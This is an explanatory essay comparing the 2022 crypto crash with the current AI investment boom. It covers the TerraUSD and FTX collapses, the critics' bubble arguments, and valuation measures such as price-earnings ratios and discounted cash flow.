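# Whether AI valuations will fall the way crypto did in 2022, and what the failed crypto predictions teach

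## The 2022 crypto crash and the AI investment boom

Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that people trade on shared public ledgers called blockchains. Between November 2021 and November 2022 they lost about three quarters of their total value, and several of the largest crypto companies went bankrupt. On 30 November 2022, nineteen days after the biggest of those bankruptcies, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and an investment boom in artificial intelligence followed. Some critics who had called crypto a bubble now say the same of AI and expect its valuations to fall as crypto's did.

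A *bubble* is a period when prices stand far above what an asset's future income or use can justify. Nobody knows the future income, so people often argue about whether a bubble exists until well after it has ended. A *drawdown* is the percentage fall from a peak price to a later low, whatever the cause. In a *bust*, prices fall a long way and stay down, firms fail, and new funding drops. Many drawdowns never become busts. For example, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia lost about two thirds of their value during the crypto crash, but Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world.

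Bitcoin, the oldest and largest cryptocurrency, peaked near $69,000 in November 2021, when all cryptocurrencies together were worth close to $3 trillion. Its price had risen almost tenfold since January 2020, according to the Chicago Fed's *A Retrospective on the Crypto Runs of 2022* (2023). Crypto companies ran many Super Bowl commercials in early 2022, and the crypto critic Molly White told Michigan Public (2022) that "peak hype" came that January and February, at least two months after Bitcoin's price peak.

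Bitcoin fell about 78%, from a peak of $69,000 to a low of roughly $15,500 in November 2022. Someone who had bought at the top then needed the price to multiply by almost four and a half to break even. *Year in a word* (Oliver, 2022) put the fall for crypto as a whole at 70% by late December, a loss of more than $2 trillion. It added that many people blamed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which had spent the year raising interest rates. That view has some support, because Bitcoin had already lost nearly half its price by the first week of May 2022, before any of the famous failures. It lost more than half of its remaining value while those failures unfolded, but rates were still rising too, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

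### How TerraUSD held its peg and lost it

The failures began with a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold a fixed price, or *peg*, usually one US dollar. An ordinary issuer takes in a dollar, hands out a token, and keeps *reserves*, such as US government debt, so that it can pay the dollar back when a holder returns the token (*redemption*). Tether, the largest stablecoin, works this way and survived 2022, which many critics had not expected.

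TerraUSD, or UST, worked differently. Terraform Labs, a company founded by Do Kwon and Daniel Shin, backed it with LUNA, a second token the company had created. A program on Terra's blockchain let anyone destroy one UST and receive a dollar's worth of new LUNA, or destroy a dollar's worth of LUNA and receive one new UST. If UST slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for a dollar's worth of LUNA, sell the LUNA and keep two cents, minus fees. Each trade removed a UST from circulation, which pushed the price back towards a dollar. When UST rose above a dollar, traders could profit by doing the reverse.

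The weakness is that each UST is swapped for one dollar's worth of new LUNA, so the number of coins created rises as LUNA's price falls. With LUNA at $100, swapping a billion UST creates 10 million LUNA. At $1 it creates a billion, and at one cent, 100 billion. In what traders call a death spiral, the new coins dilute the old ones and push the price down, so the next swap has to create still more.

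*Anatomy of a Run*, by Liu, Makarov and Schoar, is the most detailed study of the collapse. It compares UST to debt that a company can convert into new shares. If LUNA's buyers had understood that every UST in circulation was a claim on LUNA, they would have paid less for LUNA before any swaps took place, and the swaps need not have moved the price. But social media discussions suggest that many people valued LUNA with little thought for how much UST was outstanding. For them, the danger point was when the total value of LUNA fell to that of UST.

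People held UST mostly for the interest. Anchor, a lending program on the Terra blockchain, paid depositors about 19.5% a year, while other large stablecoins earned 2–3% on comparable programs. Anchor never earned enough from its borrowers to pay this. Liu and colleagues calculate that its borrowing rate, after subsidies, was always lower than its deposit rate, and that between 20% and 60% of loans went to people who borrowed UST and deposited it again. By April 2022 the subsidy had reached $6 million a day. Terraform and a foundation tied to it added $71 million to Anchor's reserve in July 2021 and $510 million in February 2022, and raised both sums by converting LUNA into new UST. The supply of UST grew to 18.5 billion, of which Anchor held around 12 billion.

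On 7 May 2022, two large holders withdrew nearly 400 million UST from Anchor, and UST began to slip. Other large holders could see the withdrawals on the public blockchain and followed. This was a *run*, a rush to withdraw in which each holder fears that the others will get out first. Terraform and the foundation spent about $2.5 billion, almost all in bitcoin, buying UST and LUNA to defend the peg. Late on 9 May, the total value of LUNA fell to the total value of the outstanding UST, and UST dropped to 75 cents. By the end of 13 May, it was below 20 cents. Over the last three days of the run, the supply of LUNA rose from less than a billion coins to 5.89 trillion, and its price fell to about a millionth of a dollar. By then, about $50 billion in market value had been lost.

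The trigger for the collapse is disputed. *Stablecoins*, a 2025 survey, attributes it to an attack by large sellers together with the excess minting of LUNA. Liu and colleagues examined the transactions one by one and think manipulation by a single outsider is unlikely. Their account, in which a few big depositors lost confidence and the rest watched them leave, fits better with the faster outflow of deposits from Anchor since April. It also fits the pattern of losses. Accounts holding more than 10 million UST lost 26% on average, while those with under 1,000 lost 76%, and many owners of these small accounts were still adding money on 9 and 10 May.

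### From Terra to FTX

Terra's collapse hurt people who owned neither of its tokens because other firms had put borrowed money into Terra, and those firms had borrowed from companies that held ordinary customers' savings.

Three Arrows Capital, a crypto hedge fund, was one of the lead investors when Terra's foundation raised its first $1 billion by selling LUNA. The fund lost heavily on Terra and other bets, and a court in the British Virgin Islands ordered its liquidation in late June 2022. Its lenders included the industry's main savings platforms. According to the Chicago Fed, it had borrowed about $2.4 billion from Genesis, $1 billion from BlockFi, nearly $700 million from Voyager Digital (about half of it in bitcoin) and $75 million from Celsius. Voyager and Celsius had lent without collateral, so they had nothing to seize when the fund failed.

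These platforms offered what looked like savings accounts. In August 2021 they advertised 7.4% to 9% on stablecoins, when most US bank accounts paid almost nothing, and customers could withdraw at any time. The platforms funded these rates by putting the money into risky investments that they could not sell quickly. Such a firm can be *illiquid*, unable to make payments due today regardless of what it owns, or *insolvent*, owing more than it owns. Customers can rarely tell which. They also had no deposit insurance, so it made sense to withdraw at the first bad news and leave the loss to slower customers.

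Celsius had about $935 million in TerraUSD and Anchor, far more than it had lent to Three Arrows. Its customers withdrew 20% of their funds in the days after Terra fell, then another 10% over four days in June, before Celsius stopped withdrawals on 12 June. The run on Voyager began that same day, and its customers withdrew 39% of their money over the next three weeks. These firms had little or no safety margin. When Celsius could no longer pass its own internal stress test in 2022, it replaced the test with an easier one.

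At this point FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, appeared to be rescuing other firms. It put money into BlockFi, and Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried had also co-founded, gave Voyager a credit line. But Alameda was in trouble too. Its lenders, shaken by the failures around them, asked for their money back in June, and Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' money. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, described this at the trial where Bankman-Fried was convicted of fraud in November 2023.

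The hole stayed hidden until early November 2022, when the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token FTX had created, and the rival exchange Binance announced that it would sell its own holding of that token. FTX's customers withdrew $7.8 billion between 6 and 11 November, a quarter of all customer funds going in a single day. Bankman-Fried said FTX had held enough ready money for 24 average days of withdrawals, which turned out to be about 80% of what customers took on the worst day. The shortfall in customer money was around $8 billion, so more ready cash would only have delayed the end. BlockFi and Genesis followed FTX down. The Chicago Fed pieced together the dates and outflows from bankruptcy filings:

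| Platform | Largest run in the filings | Withdrawals stopped | Bankruptcy | Customers owed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 20% of customer funds, 9–20 May 2022 | 12 June 2022 | 13 July 2022 | 542,333 |
| Voyager Digital | 39%, 12 June–2 July 2022 | 1 July 2022 | 5 July 2022 | 975,521 |
| FTX | 37%, 6–11 November 2022 | 8–11 November 2022 | 11 November 2022 | 1,869,269 |
| BlockFi | 12%, 9–16 November 2022 | 11 November 2022 | 28 November 2022 | 599,766 |
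| Genesis | 21%, 7–15 November 2022 | 16 November 2022 | 19 January 2023 | about 340,600 |

BlockFi's row understates its troubles because billions of dollars had been withdrawn earlier in the year, before the 90 days that the filings cover. The damage outside crypto was small. The Chicago Fed judged that most of the instability had stayed within the crypto business, although Silvergate and Signature, two banks with many crypto clients, suffered heavy withdrawals and had shut down by the spring of 2023.

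### The size of the AI boom

Private investment in AI companies worldwide kept falling in the year after ChatGPT appeared and began to grow again only in 2024. It fell from $145 billion in 2021 to $113 billion in 2022 and $104 billion in 2023, before rising to $151 billion in 2024 and $345 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). About half of the 2025 total went to generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

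The 2026 figures are larger again, though they come from a different count. The data firm Crunchbase recorded $510 billion in venture funding, meaning investment in young private companies of every kind, in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). OpenAI and its rival Anthropic took 43% of it. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports that total funding fell 25% from the second quarter to the third, to $159 billion, of which AI companies received $102 billion. The second-quarter total included a single $65 billion Anthropic round, and without it funding would have risen in the third quarter, so the drop may not be the start of a retreat.

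Venture funding is now a smaller part of the boom than *capital spending*, which is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the chips inside them. Most of this spending comes from the *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year, and their expected spending for the full year at $720–740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of as much as $828 billion when SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is added. Some of this money is not for AI. Amazon, for example, spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, and cloud data centres also do a good deal of ordinary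 computing. Fitzgerald thinks the four hyperscalers are likely to spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. How much the companies borrow to pay for this, and whether revenue will cover it, matters a great deal for any bust.

In July 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, became the first public company worth $4 trillion, more than all cryptocurrencies combined at their 2021 peak. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and Anthropic at $183 billion that September. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. In early December 2026 OpenAI, still private, was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, reportedly reduced from a higher target. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised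 revenue, a projection of recent sales over a full year, at about $50 billion. At that valuation, investors would be paying 25 times a year's sales for a company that had just missed its own sales target. Shares in Nvidia and several other AI suppliers were falling at the time.

### Three questions in one

Whether AI will go the way of crypto is really several questions, which could have different answers. The simplest is whether AI prices will fall, and how far. Very high valuations make a large drop easy to imagine, but that is true of most booms, and Nvidia has previously lost two thirds of its market value and recovered.

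Even if AI valuations fall, they may not fall the way crypto did. Crypto's collapse spread through a token whose only real backing was another token from the same issuer, savings that customers could withdraw on demand, and unsecured loans between fragile firms. AI companies may not have these weaknesses, though they may have others, such as debt or dependence on a few big customers. If so, the fall could be slower or do its damage elsewhere.

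The timing of Terra's collapse was hard to predict. UST had already lost its peg once, in May 2021, when LUNA's total value sank close to that of the UST outstanding and large depositors left Anchor, much as they would a year later. Terraform swapped UST for LUNA to prop up the price, and the trading firm Jump Trading also bought UST, according to a lawsuit by US regulators. Depositors didn't know about this, and Liu and colleagues infer from their behaviour that they took the recovery as a sign that the system was sound. A critic who said in May 2021 that Terra was about to collapse would have been right about the mechanism but would have looked wrong for the next twelve months, while the supply of UST grew from roughly 2 billion to 18.5 billion.

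## The case that AI will deflate as crypto did

David Gerard and Amy Castor had criticized the whole crypto business, and Tether in particular, for years. In June 2023, with crypto quiet after the crash, they turned to AI. Castor and Gerard (2023) wrote in *Crypto collapse* that it was "the same grift" and "frequently the same grifters".

Castor and Gerard saw a resemblance between AI and crypto beyond the people who had moved from one to the other. They argued that the phrase "artificial intelligence" has covered many unrelated programs since the 1950s, much as "Web3" covered almost anything with a blockchain in it. Each new method attracts enthusiasm and money, and an "AI winter" follows when the method disappoints. They described ChatGPT as a hugely scaled-up autocomplete with no way to tell whether its text is true, and thought people believed in it because they readily imagine a mind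 behind a fluent program. Two experienced lawyers had recently given a court citations that ChatGPT had made up. Castor and Gerard therefore thought the main risk in AI, as in crypto, was that gullible people would trust dishonest promoters and the press would help those promoters.

Castor and Gerard also cited the technology writer Anil Dash, who thought venture capitalists were repeating what they had done with Uber, Airbnb and crypto, which was to break the law on a large scale and then push for new laws that fit what they had done. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just asked the US Senate to license large AI providers, and Castor and Gerard saw this as an attempt to keep rivals out. Altman also had his own cryptocurrency, Worldcoin.

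They acknowledged that the technology is "interesting and does things", and that an AI assistant for programmers often wrote working code. They made no forecast about prices, so someone could have agreed with everything they said about the promoters and still bought Nvidia shares.

### From bad products to a falling Bitcoin

Ten months later, Gerard (2024) made the forecast in *Pivot to AI*, describing a chain of events that starts with hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. A language model produces true and false statements in the same way, by continuing a text with whatever is statistically likely to follow, so in his view every answer is a hallucination and some happen to be correct. He thought the problem was getting worse because AI companies had run out of text free of earlier AI output and were considering training models on the output of other models.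 He took it as established that this makes models produce gibberish. The companies were promising to replace people even in work where details matter, and Gerard did not see how they could get from there to a profitable product.

Gerard thought investors could still keep such companies, and the hype around them, going for another couple of years, because family offices, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds had hundreds of billions of dollars and were desperate for returns. But he saw patience with AI in particular running out, and repeated a guess that the boom would last only until the end of 2024. His example was Stability AI, an image-generation company that raised $100 million at a $1 billion valuation, had $4 million in cash left by October 2023, and at one point could not pay Amazon for its computing.

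The damage would then spread to people who never invested in a startup. AI shares were holding up the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so Gerard expected technology shares to crash once the venture money stopped. He expected bitcoin to fall even further, writing "Whenever the NASDAQ catches a cold, bitcoin catches COVID," but he gave no figures.

Gerard did not think AI was built like crypto, though. He compared crypto to a Ponzi scheme, in which early investors profit from the money that later investors put in. He argued that crypto keeps coming back because ordinary holders dream of getting rich for nothing, a dream AI does not offer them. He therefore expected AI to crash because of its other similarities to crypto, and to run out of supporters sooner because it lacks this appeal. His argument leaves out customer revenue, which can also sustain a business without a Ponzi structure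 and may continue after the speculators have left.

The claim about products has held up worst. Models kept improving after April 2024 despite the supposed shortage of clean text, and a useless product would be unlikely to bring in as much revenue as OpenAI now has. But models still hallucinate. In late 2025 the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the consulting firm Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a $440,000 report it had prepared with AI. He also quoted Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, who found that people without lawyers accounted for most of the US cases in which someone had filed AI-invented material. Such errors still cost people money and lose them lawsuits. These incidents are weak evidence of whether errors are becoming more frequent, since wider use would produce more incidents even if each answer were more reliable.

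Gerard's account of the funding is also out of date. Venture funding in 2026 shows that he underestimated how much investors had to spend, and the hyperscalers can also draw on profits from their large existing businesses. If venture investors lost patience, many startups could still fail, but that would no longer be enough to end the boom.

### Greed, fear and the rate of return

Richard Murphy, a British accountant and campaigner, argued in an October 2025 video that greed drives crypto and fear drives AI (transcribed in Tax Research UK's *Crypto or AI*, 2025). He said crypto's value depends almost entirely on finding new buyers, each of whom hopes to sell to a bigger fool. Large companies, in his account, spend billions on AI because a competitor might find a use for it that they have missed. He thinks the fear is worse because they don't know what that use would be.

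He expected both markets to collapse when new money stopped coming in. For AI, he thought this would happen when investors realised that the spending would not earn a return soon enough for them. He allowed that real productivity gains might appear in 20 or 25 years.

That concession makes the argument stronger. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year should pay about 15 cents today for a dollar that arrives in 20 years, and about 9 cents if it takes 25. So even if AI does much of what its makers promise, today's prices could still be far too high if it does so late. This argument doesn't require believing that chatbots are useless. Murphy believed something close to that, and said that AI can only rearrange what exists and cannot create anything new. That claim is no longer tenable now that models have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but his point about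 the rate of return doesn't depend on it.

The explanation by fear is weaker. A panicking company and one with good reason to expect customers would both build data centres as fast as they could, so we cannot tell from the spending which we are looking at. The claim that prices fall when money stops coming in is also nearly true by definition, and would apply equally to houses. The more important questions are why the money would stop and whether it would come back. Money did come back to crypto. A week after Murphy's video, *Crypto lost 1,000 jobs to AI since ChatGPT launched* (Garcia, 2025) put the total value of all cryptocurrencies at over $4 trillion that year, well above the 2021 peak.

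### Did the money and the people come from crypto?

Castor, Gerard and Murphy claim that the same investors and promoters are behind both booms, that both booms need a steady supply of new money, and that both promise far more than anyone can use. The first claim is the easiest to check, and much of it is true.

Castor and Gerard's list included Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that had published a glowing profile of Sam Bankman-Fried, later deleted it, and filled its home page with AI. It also included Paradigm, a crypto investment firm that had just removed every mention of crypto from its home page. In *A new Paradigm*, Sraders (2023) quoted Paradigm's chief operating officer, who said the new wording did not "reflect a pivot away from crypto", and its co-founder Matt Huang, who said that some of the research team had been "tinkering with AI". Some of the founders Paradigm had backed were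 still annoyed. Castor and Gerard were right early about the direction. Three years later, Paradigm's *Announcing Our Fourth Fund* (2026) described a new $1.2 billion fund as investing "first in crypto, and now across AI, robotics, and other frontiers".

The most prominent crypto investor to turn to AI is the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had raised $9.8 billion across five crypto funds. In May 2026 a spokesperson told *Fortune* that the latest, a $2.2 billion fund, was "100% dedicated to investing in crypto entrepreneurs". In June the firm's crypto arm led a $33 million investment in Ornn, which develops financial products for the AI computing market. In October the arm changed its name from a16z Crypto to a16z Frontier and added AI and robotics to its remit (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Venture giant Andreessen Horowitz drops 'crypto' from name of blockchain fund*). Chris Dixon,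 who runs it, called this an expansion and said it would keep investing in crypto (cdixon, 2026, *a16z Frontier*). His reason for the change was that banks and payment companies now use blockchains routinely, so "crypto company" no longer describes much.

Other crypto funds also looked beyond crypto. Haun Ventures, which raised $1 billion in 2026, said its interest in finance "includes crypto, but is bigger than that". Fortune (2026) reported that Framework, another crypto fund, was promoting a stake in a robotics data startup. Jesse Walden, whose firm Variant raised a fund for both AI and crypto, said that within four years "crypto investor" would sound as odd as "Internet investor" (Roberts, *Variant raises $222 million for new fund*, 2026). Stock investors were also switching to AI. In PYMNTS's *Crypto Stocks Suffer as Investors Send AI Soaring* (2026), Swiss-based investor Daniel Koss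 compared himself to "a cave man who found fire" after making the switch.

All this is good evidence that crypto investors followed the AI boom, but it is poor evidence that they caused it. Most of the funds changed course in 2026, more than three years into the boom, and they are small. The new funds at a16z, Paradigm, Haun and Variant total about $4.6 billion. Even if all of it had gone into AI in the first half of 2026, it would have been less than 1% of worldwide venture funding for those six months. Crypto companies raised $10.8 billion in the same period, according to Huxiu's *a16z"杀死"Crypto* (2026), or about 2% of the total. The investor Michael Dempsey said in EconoTimes' *Compound Partner Says AI Is Drawing Builders From Crypto* that crypto venture activity had been close to dormant for nearly two years while founders pursued AI. That seems too strong given how much crypto companies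 still raised, but they raised far less than AI companies did.

Some money may have moved from crypto to AI less visibly. The assets of a16z's crypto funds fell by almost 40% between 2024 and 2025, to $9.5 billion, while the parent firm's passed $100 billion. Fortune (2026) attributed part of the fall to paying investors back, which one source said the firm had timed for crypto's 2025 highs. Those investors could have put their profits into AI without any fund changing its name, though nothing public shows how many did.

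The figures on workers are smaller and less clear. In its 2025 report on the industry, a16z counted about 1,000 people who had left crypto for AI startups since ChatGPT appeared, and a similar number who had joined crypto from other industries, according to Garcia. Digital Watch's *Crypto hiring snaps back as AI cools* cites the same report for more than 12,000 arrivals from technology firms, 6,000 from finance and consulting, and a net gain of 1,000. The two accounts are consistent only if Garcia's are net figures, with much larger movements in each direction. The source also calls for some caution, since a16z owns a great deal of crypto and benefits if the industry looks healthy. Even so, a mass migration of crypto workers into AI would be hard to hide in such a count. Daren Matsuoka, a partner at the firm, said there seemed to be one because ChatGPT arrived so soon after FTX collapsed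 that crypto looked hopeless just when AI looked most promising.

### If the people were different

Venture capitalists back whatever is new. Dixon earlier invested in virtual-reality headsets, delivery drones and the crypto exchange Coinbase, and some of those investments did well. Because the same investors join both good and bad booms, their presence in AI is weak evidence of which kind this is. But their record matters when they make the promises. A firm that can go from "100%" crypto to AI and robotics in five months is not a reliable guide to where technology will be in ten years, and anyone who relies on the word of AI's promoters to estimate its future revenue should lower that estimate.

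Even if nobody in AI had ever been involved in crypto, the hyperscalers would be spending as heavily on data centres, OpenAI's valuation would be as high relative to its sales, and AI would depend as much on new money. That dependence works differently in the two markets. A bitcoin pays its owner nothing, so the owner profits only if somebody later offers more. An AI company has customers, and needs investors to cover whatever its sales do not. If the investors leave, a company that earns more than its running costs can stop expanding and survive, probably at a much lower valuation, but a company whose sales fall short of those costs, as Stability AI's did in 2023, cannot.

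There is also still a gap between promise and use, but the question now is how large it is. In 2024 Gerard could ask whether AI did anything worth paying for, but by late 2026 customers were paying for it. Even Dixon says that people have so far mostly used AI to do existing work, such as coding, "faster, better, and cheaper", and that the entirely new uses are still to come. The critics would still be right about prices if AI earned less than investors have paid for, or took too long to earn it.

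## The case that crypto is the wrong comparison

Many people who follow AI valuations closely think crypto is a poor guide to them, but for opposite reasons. Some think the comparison makes AI look too fragile. The large AI companies sell products and earn money, so if their shares are overpriced, the shares can fall and the companies will survive. Others think it makes AI look too safe, because crypto's losses in 2022 mostly stayed within crypto, while AI companies dominate the main share indices and borrow far more than crypto firms did. Both groups usually prefer to compare AI with the dot-com boom, when investors bid up internet and telecoms shares until March 2000.

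### Prices and profits

Investors usually judge a stock's valuation by its price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. At a ratio of 25, an investor pays $25 for each dollar of annual profit. Analysts often prefer the forward ratio, which uses the profit they expect over the next 12 months. Bitcoin has no price-earnings ratio because it has no earnings.

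Measured by share prices relative to expected earnings, the AI boom looks much milder than the dot-com boom. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain*, cites Jeff Buchbinder of LPL Financial, who put technology shares at about 25 times forward earnings in May 2026, against 58 times at the 2000 peak. The technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 had risen about 140% since ChatGPT came out, compared with 1,090% between Netscape's stock market debut and the dot-com peak. Ma (2025), in *What bubble?*, reported that Oxford Economics found 4% of the technology and telecoms companies in the S&P 500 were losing money, compared with 12% just before the dot-com bust. That count leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was not profitable at the time.

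The first camp hopes that profits will catch up with prices. In April, Fortune (2026) gave the example of Nvidia, whose forward price-to-earnings ratio had dropped from the low 30s to around 20 while its earnings kept growing fast. A ratio can fall from 32 to 20 with no change in the share price if expected profits rise 60%.

John Higgins, an economist at the London research firm Capital Economics, told Rogelberg in March 2026 that if valuation is the test, "there's an argument that the bubble has burst" (*One AI bubble has already burst*, 2026). The technology sector's forward price-earnings ratio was the lowest since the pandemic. Higgins's price-earnings figures for the sector's two peaks were nearly 75% in late 2024 and more than 150% in the dot-com years.

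Those percentages are puzzling, since a ratio of 150% would mean that a share cost only a year and a half of profits. Tatananni's *Has the AI Bubble Burst Already?* says the same research note is about the technology sector's valuation premium, so the figures are probably how much more investors paid for a dollar of profit in technology than elsewhere. That fits the other dot-com numbers, because ratios of 58 for technology and just over 24 for the whole S&P 500 give a premium of about 140%. On this reading, the AI premium peaked at about half the dot-com level and then shrank. By April the technology sector's forward ratio was below that of industrial companies, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Fortune.

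Higgins still saw a risk in AI shares, because he thought the bubble might now be in earnings, especially those of chipmakers. If demand for AI disappoints, profits will fall, and share prices will fall with them even if the price-to-earnings ratio stays the same.

This happened to some solid-looking companies after 2000. Smith (2025), in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*, recalls that telecoms companies laid more than 80 million miles of fibre-optic cable, most of which was still unused four years after the crash. Revenue at Ciena, which sold them equipment, fell from $1.6 billion to $300 million, and its shares lost 98%. Ciena had real customers, but they had built too much and stopped buying. Nvidia's largest customers are also in a building boom, so its low ratio is reassuring only if they keep building.

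By June, Higgins was more pessimistic. Investing.com's *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom* (2026) reports that he now gave more weight to the cyclically adjusted ratio, or CAPE, which divides prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. The S&P 500's CAPE was above 40, close to the dot-com peak of 43.8 given in CEPR's *AI Bubble Monitor* (2026), while its forward ratio was only about 21. US shares therefore looked reasonably priced relative to forecast profits, but nearly as expensive as in 2000 relative to the past decade's profits. Higgins doubted that the recent growth in earnings would last.

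His colleague Vicky Redwood has made the most detailed forecast of a mild ending. Ma (2026) reported it in November in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*. Redwood calculated that AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned spending. She doubts that it will, and expects capital spending to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by around 10% in 2028. But she thinks the hyperscalers will keep replacing old equipment and competing for a market in which the winner may take most of the profit, so investment should settle at a lower level without collapsing abruptly. She expects the S&P 500 to end 2027 about 17% below its October 2026 peak, and technology shares to fall considerably more.

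### What cash flow changes

Cash flow gives an asset a value that doesn't depend on finding another buyer. The simplest way to work out that value assumes that the income grows at the same rate forever:

price = next year's income / (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the yearly growth of the income. A dollar due in a year is worth 1/(1 + r) dollars today. The following year's income is (1 + g) times as large, but investors discount it twice. Each year therefore adds (1 + g)/(1 + r) times as much to the price as the year before, and the sum of this infinite series gives the formula as long as r is greater than g.

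For a company that will earn its owners $1 billion next year, the formula gives these prices:

| Required return (r) | Growth (g) | Price as a multiple of income | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6% | 50 | $50 billion |
| 8% | 5% | 33 | $33 billion |
| 9% | 5% | 25 | $25 billion |
| 9% | 0% | 11 | $11 billion |

Between the first row and the third, investors lower their growth forecast by one percentage point and require a return one point higher, perhaps because interest rates have risen. The company loses half its value, although it will still earn $1 billion next year. If investors stop expecting any growth, its value falls 78%, as much as Bitcoin fell between 2021 and 2022. The price moves this much because most of it depends on income in the distant future. In the first row, the first ten years of income account for only 17% of the price.

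An income doesn't protect shareholders from a crypto-sized loss, but it gives new investors a reason to buy. Someone who buys the whole company for $11 billion earns 9% a year even if they can never resell it. Bitcoin and gold produce no income, so the formula values both at zero. They may still be worth something, but buyers can't use income to judge when the price has fallen far enough.

The formula is too simple for real AI companies, since none can outgrow the economy forever. "Income" also has to mean cash the owners could take out, which may be much less than reported profit. A company pays for chips at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, so its profits look better than its cash flow while it expands quickly. According to Tatananni, a Morgan Stanley analyst expected the hyperscalers' capital spending to reach about 34% of their sales in 2026, slightly more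 than the 32% recorded around 2000. Price-earnings ratios make these companies look cheaper than a cash-based measure would.

The income must also go to the company whose shares the investor owns. The economist Paul Krugman accepts that AI may raise profits across the economy, but doubts that today's leading companies will earn them, because cheap Chinese models do most of what the best American ones can. He writes in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026) that investors have priced the hyperscalers as "future Microsofts" when they could turn out like WorldCom, a telecoms company that went bankrupt after the dot-com boom.

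Jason Furman, a former White House economist, sees the same weakness but is wary of calling a bubble. In Krugman (2026), *bubbel trubbel*, he points out that even a small chance of Anthropic taking over everything could justify its price. If it had a 5% chance of being worth $35 trillion and were otherwise worth nothing, $1.75 trillion would be a fair price, ignoring any discount for the wait. Buyers at that price would still lose everything 19 times out of 20, so a crash would not by itself prove that they had overpaid. Furman is also cautious because he called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, and its shares have since risen about 2,000%.

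### Why an AI bust could be worse than crypto's

Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is a bigger bubble than the dot-com boom was. His evidence in February 2024 was the median price-earnings ratio of the ten most valuable US companies, which Fortune (2024) put at around 40, compared with 23 to 26 between 1995 and 2000. Morris (2025) reported in *Apollo's chief economist warns the AI bubble is even worse* that Sløk repeated the argument in July 2025.

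Sløk's figures seem to contradict Buchbinder's because the two men measured different things. Buchbinder looked at technology shares, while Sløk looked at the largest companies of any kind, which in 2000 included General Electric and Exxon Mobil. Sløk's measure leaves out the smaller internet companies that had many of the most extreme prices that year. His figures are good evidence that the largest companies were more expensive in 2024 than in 2000, but not that AI shares were more expensive than internet shares had been. He accepts that many of today's largest companies are profitable. The financial historian Paul Marsh told The Irish Times (*Is the 'AI bubble' really worse than the dotcom years?*, 2024) that the question today "is whether the price is too high", and that nobody is asking whether the companies are junk.

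The size of these companies is a better reason for concern. In May 2026 the ten largest made up 41% of the S&P 500's value and 34% of its profits, according to Lichtenberg, so investors were paying about a third more for a dollar of their profit than for a dollar from the rest of the index. Econbrowser's *What Could Go Wrong?* (2026) valued seven of the largest technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, at $21.7 trillion in January, equal to about 12% of US households' net worth. A 20% fall in those seven would erase more than $4 trillion, about twice what crypto lost in 2022. Much of the loss would reach people who own these shares through index funds and never decided to invest in AI, whereas most crypto owners had chosen to buy it.

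Arthur Hayes, a former chief executive of the crypto exchange BitMEX, is more worried about debt. He predicts that an AI crisis would eventually make Bitcoin soar, and he has a stake in that outcome because his investment fund, Maelstrom, holds a lot of Bitcoin.

In *This Is Fine* (February 2026), Hayes described a crisis that starts because AI works well. He supposed that a fifth of America's 72 million knowledge workers, about 14 million people or nearly 9% of all US workers, lose their jobs almost at once. Many would stop repaying their loans, and banks would lose $330 billion on consumer credit and $227 billion on mortgages. After using up their reserves, the banks would lose 13% of their equity, which Hayes considered about half as bad as 2008. The largest banks would survive, but depositors would flee weaker ones until the Federal Reserve printed money to save them.

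The speed of the job losses is the weakest part of this scenario. Nine months later, Redwood still saw far less disruption than that. But she also thought AI revenue could grow tenfold by 2030 only if AI displaced workers and existing businesses much faster than it has so far. If she is right, the faster displacement needed to rescue AI's shareholders would also bring the banks closer to the crisis Hayes described.

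Hayes's next version, *Situationship*, published in August, starts with too many data centres. He argues that AI resembles the housing boom before 2008 more than the dot-com boom. In his view, lenders think they are financing technology when they are financing property filled with chips that soon become obsolete. Newer chips do far more computing in the same building, so demand for AI could keep rising after demand for new buildings has stopped. Lenders can lose most of what they lent if a data centre fails, but if it pays off they only get their money back with interest, while shareholders can make a fortune.

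Hayes expects growth in planned capital spending to slow in the second half of 2027 while lending continues. Once spending falls, he expects the weakest borrowers to fail. He thinks governments would then print money to rescue the industry in the name of national security, and that this money would push Bitcoin to $1 million.

The two essays give nearly opposite causes for the crisis, yet both conclude that Bitcoin's owners will do well, which is a reason to distrust that conclusion. It also depends on a rescue that takes the form of new money, with enough of that money going into Bitcoin. His point about lenders doesn't depend on any of this. He expects the leading AI companies to stay very profitable throughout the crisis, so the first camp's evidence about their earnings doesn't refute his point.

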